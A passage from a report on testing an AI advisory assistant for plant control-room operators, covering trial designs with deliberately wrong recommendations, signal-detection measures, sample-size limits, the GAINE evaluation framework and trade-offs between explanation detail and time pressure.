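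The AI aid mostly helped with the two tank faults. Participants who had it reacted and recovered faster on these faults, and had fewer alarms, than the group that had only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that participants with the aid acknowledged more alarms. The researchers made more than 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two could look significant by chance. The share of participants who failed outright did not differ significantly for any of the three faults. Alarm filtering had a clearer benefit in the flood, where the group with filtering but no other support failed less often than the group without it.

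Working operators may not show the same effects. An experienced operator may need less help with a simple pressure fault, and may cope with a flood in ways that a student hasn't learned. But the results are a good reason to test explanations during a flood as well as on a quiet shift.

### A test for the column

The test should compare three conditions: plant data alone, the data with a recommendation, and the data with the same recommendation and its explanation. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the recommendation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the explanation. A test that only compared operators with and without an assistant would mix the two effects.

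The wrong recommendations should contain different kinds of error, because an explanation that exposes one may hide another.

| Planted error | Example | How the operator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad argument | "The cooling water is fine because the valve is fully open" | Compare the valve position with the flow |
| Unsupportive source | A link to the March work order as proof of fouling now | Read that the crew cleaned the tubes |
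| Missing evidence | No mention of a flow of 140 m³/h | Open the flow trend |
| Misleading confidence | "95%" for a type of diagnosis that is right 60% of the time | Open the record of past diagnoses |
| Out-of-date reading | "Flow 220 m³/h", taken an hour ago | Check the time of the reading |
| Wrong action | "Cooling-water pump failed; cut feed by 15%" | Ask whether the action restores the water flow |

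Each wrong recommendation needs a right one that looks like it, or operators might learn to reject messages by their style. For example, the simulated condenser could really be fouled, with the flow at 220 m³/h, and the message could have the same length, tone and stated confidence as the wrong one. A few students could try the material first to find cases where the wording gives the answer away.

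To keep its length practical, the test would use 24 short trials. The recommendation would be right in 12 and wrong in 12, and half of each group would include an explanation. In each trial, the operator would have up to three minutes, the time before the column's first alarm, to accept the recommendation, reject it and name another action, or say that they were still checking. The whole set would take at most 72 minutes.

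In eight longer trials, the simulated plant would keep running for 18 minutes while operators read, checked and acted. Six of these trials would cover each of the three conditions twice, with any advice right once and wrong once. The other two would add an alarm flood to explained recommendations, one right and one wrong. The eight trials would take 2 hours 24 minutes, so the whole test would need two sessions. Assessors should use several pairs of similar-looking faults, because an operator who makes a mistake over the water flow once will check it next time. They should vary which faults appear under which condition, and in what order.

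For each trial, assessors should record the first decision, the action and the outcome separately. An operator who rejects "fouling" but then blames a faulty pressure sensor counts as correct when calculating d′, although the column may still trip. Another may accept the feed cut, notice that the pressure is still rising and start the standby pump in time. As in the earlier planted-error example, the operator has 13 minutes to find the real fault, which must include time for both reading and checking.

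Decision times are most informative when assessors report them separately for correct and incorrect decisions. Faster decisions are an improvement only if operators don't accept more wrong recommendations. Operators could also rate their workload on the NASA Task Load Index after each longer trial, to show whether an explanation improves decisions but requires much more effort.

Assessors should measure situation awareness with factual questions as well as ratings, because operators can feel well informed while missing the decisive reading. They could pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask for the water flow, whether the pressure is rising or falling, and how long remains before the trip. The pause should come after the operator's decision, since asking about the flow earlier would point to the fault. Only some trials should include the pause, because it interrupts the response that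 the assessors are timing.

### Few operators, many trials

The biggest limit on such a test is access to staff. Walker and colleagues write that nuclear employees are hard to reach because they work in highly secure buildings. They could run their survey only because the company held its expo at a training centre outside the security fence. At least three control-room operators saw the software there. The hidden-forecast study by Brorsson and colleagues had 14 operators. An ordinary chemical plant may have no more than 14 for one unit.

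Repeated trials help, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. A standard formula estimates how many independent judgments they are worth:

effective judgments = (operators × trials each) ÷ [1 + (trials each − 1) × r]

Here r measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical answers. With r at 0.2, the wrong recommendations in the short trials would give these results:

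| Operators | Wrong recommendations each | Total judgments | Effective judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 45 |
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 51 |
| 24 | 12 | 288 | 90 |

Doubling the trials adds only six effective judgments, while doubling the operators adds 45. With 12 operators, no number of trials would yield more than 60 effective judgments. There is good reason to have every operator judge recommendations both with and without explanations, because stable differences between people then largely cancel out and fewer effective judgments are lost.

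A test of 12 operators from one plant on variations of one pump failure doesn't represent operators at other plants or a range of faults, however many trials it includes. More trials also can't recapture an operator's first reaction to a new type of error. A mixed-effects model, which has separate statistical terms for operators and scenarios, can account for similarities among responses from the same operator or to the same scenario, but it can't make up for people or faults that the test left out.

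Two examples of each kind of planted error, judged by 12 operators, would give only 24 judgments per kind. If operators accepted a wrong recommendation with a bad argument in six of those judgments, the rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. The real range would be wider because the judgments aren't independent. The test could therefore reveal an error that most operators miss, but it couldn't reliably rank the six kinds.

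Operators who notice that half the recommendations are wrong will probably become more cautious, which changes c more than d′. To see how they respond when errors are rare, assessors could add a longer session of mostly right recommendations with one wrong one near the end. But each operator would supply only one useful observation, so even if all 12 rejected the wrong recommendation, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 22%.

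Repeated trials are better for testing whether people notice a gradual change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability started at 75% or 90% and stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10% without warning. It examines whether they had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

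Such a change is hard to spot early. If an update reduced the column assistant's accuracy from 90% to 80%, it would average four errors in every 20 recommendations instead of two. But an assistant still at 90% would also make four or more errors in about 13% of such sets. An operator who receives only a few recommendations a week could take months to notice the decline, so the plant should also track accuracy from confirmed faults.

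### When to run each test

A plant should involve operators before the product is finished. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for deciding which evaluations an LLM needs and when. They adapted it from GONUKE, an earlier INL guideline for evaluating nuclear control rooms at every stage from planning to operation.

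GAINE has four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has three types of evaluation. Verification checks whether developers built the system correctly, validation checks whether it does its intended job, and benchmarking compares it with other systems or earlier versions. Each type has an automated and a human form, which makes 24 categories in all. Tests for the column assistant could fit into the phases like this:

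| Phase | Automated tests | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check that records exist and procedures are current | Engineers confirm that the equipment list connects the flow meter to the condenser |
| Development | Remove the work order or the flow reading and rerun the model | Experts judge diagnoses, and a few operators think aloud while using a prototype |
| Deployment | Test the rules, links and alerts in the complete system | Operators judge right and wrong recommendations under time limits |
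| Monitoring | Track unsupported claims and changes in the model's answers | Operators repeat a short set of planted errors, and engineers review overridden advice |

This order puts the easiest corrections first. An engineer who finds the missing flow meter in the data phase can fix one database entry. If the plant doesn't find the problem until the final operator test, it has used scarce operator time on a fault that no explanation could fix.

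Boring and colleagues allow developers to match the amount of testing to the risk, and suggest that a minor update to an established LLM may need only a limited set of tests. For an assistant that advises on rising pressure, even a limited set should include a few deliberately wrong recommendations, because a small change in wording could make operators more willing to accept bad advice.

GAINE is a proposed framework with two short examples, one on digitising old reactor records and the other on small language models that search and summarise nuclear documents. Boring and colleagues report that automated and human evaluation results did not always agree in the second example, but they give no figures. The framework doesn't yet specify measures or pass marks. It leaves usability largely to future guidance, so a plant would have to add its own tests of whether operators understand an explanation.

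### When the four qualities conflict

Fuller evidence can improve an explanation, but it takes longer to read. At 200 words a minute, expanding the 63-word column rationale to 160 words adds about half a minute, and opening four links for 20 seconds each adds another 80 seconds. On a quiet shift, an operator with 13 minutes to find the fault has time for this. In the alarm flood that Hollifield described, with 118 alarms in 40 minutes, about five more alarms would arrive during that extra time.

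People may still ask for more information. In 17 of 22 responses at INL's expo, people said that nothing on the VIPER screen was unnecessary, and several wanted additional readings. In the seven-person study, two participants found the diagnostic data unclear because the screen was so complex. Some expo visitors suggested showing an overview first and details on request. This saves time, but operators open the details only if something in the overview gives them a reason to, so the overview should include the reading that best tests the diagnosis.

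Expressing doubt can also discourage operators from acting when they should. Suppose a general warning on every message led the operator in the earlier example to accept only 14 of the 20 right recommendations and 7 of the 20 wrong ones. Then d′ would be 0.91, almost the same as before, and c would be −0.07. The warning would have removed the operator's extra willingness to accept recommendations without making the operator better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A specific check, such as "compare the flow with 220 m³/h", is more likely to raise d′ because it gives the operator new information.

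If the assistant shows its full prompt and every tool call, its explanation can be easier to inspect but harder to understand. A short message with a separate trace avoids most of this conflict, as long as operators can still verify a claim within their time limit.

A plant therefore shouldn't combine the qualities into one average score. An assistant could score 95 out of 100 each for clarity, its links and calibration, but 35 for showing missing evidence, and still average 80, even though failing to show missing evidence could allow the column to trip.

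Averaging over errors can be just as misleading. Suppose assessors test two explanation formats, each with 100 wrong recommendations, of which 80 would only reduce production and 20 would lead to a trip.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Costly errors accepted | 20 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Dangerous errors accepted | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All errors accepted | 24% | 22% |

Format B has the better average, but operators accept 70% of its dangerous errors. An average over operators can hide a similar problem. If 11 of 12 operators reject a dangerous recommendation and the twelfth accepts it every time, the acceptance rate is only about 8%, but the column is at risk whenever that operator is on duty.

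Serious errors need their own pass marks, which the plant should set before the test. Even a perfect result may not meet them if the test includes too few judgments. To show with 95% confidence that operators accept fewer than 10% of a given kind of dangerous error, a test would need 29 independent judgments in which no operator accepted the error. Twelve operators can't supply that many for every kind. Where the plant can't test a dangerous error often enough, it should add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator noticing the error, such as software that withholds a fouling diagnosis until it has compared the cooling-water flow with the valve position.
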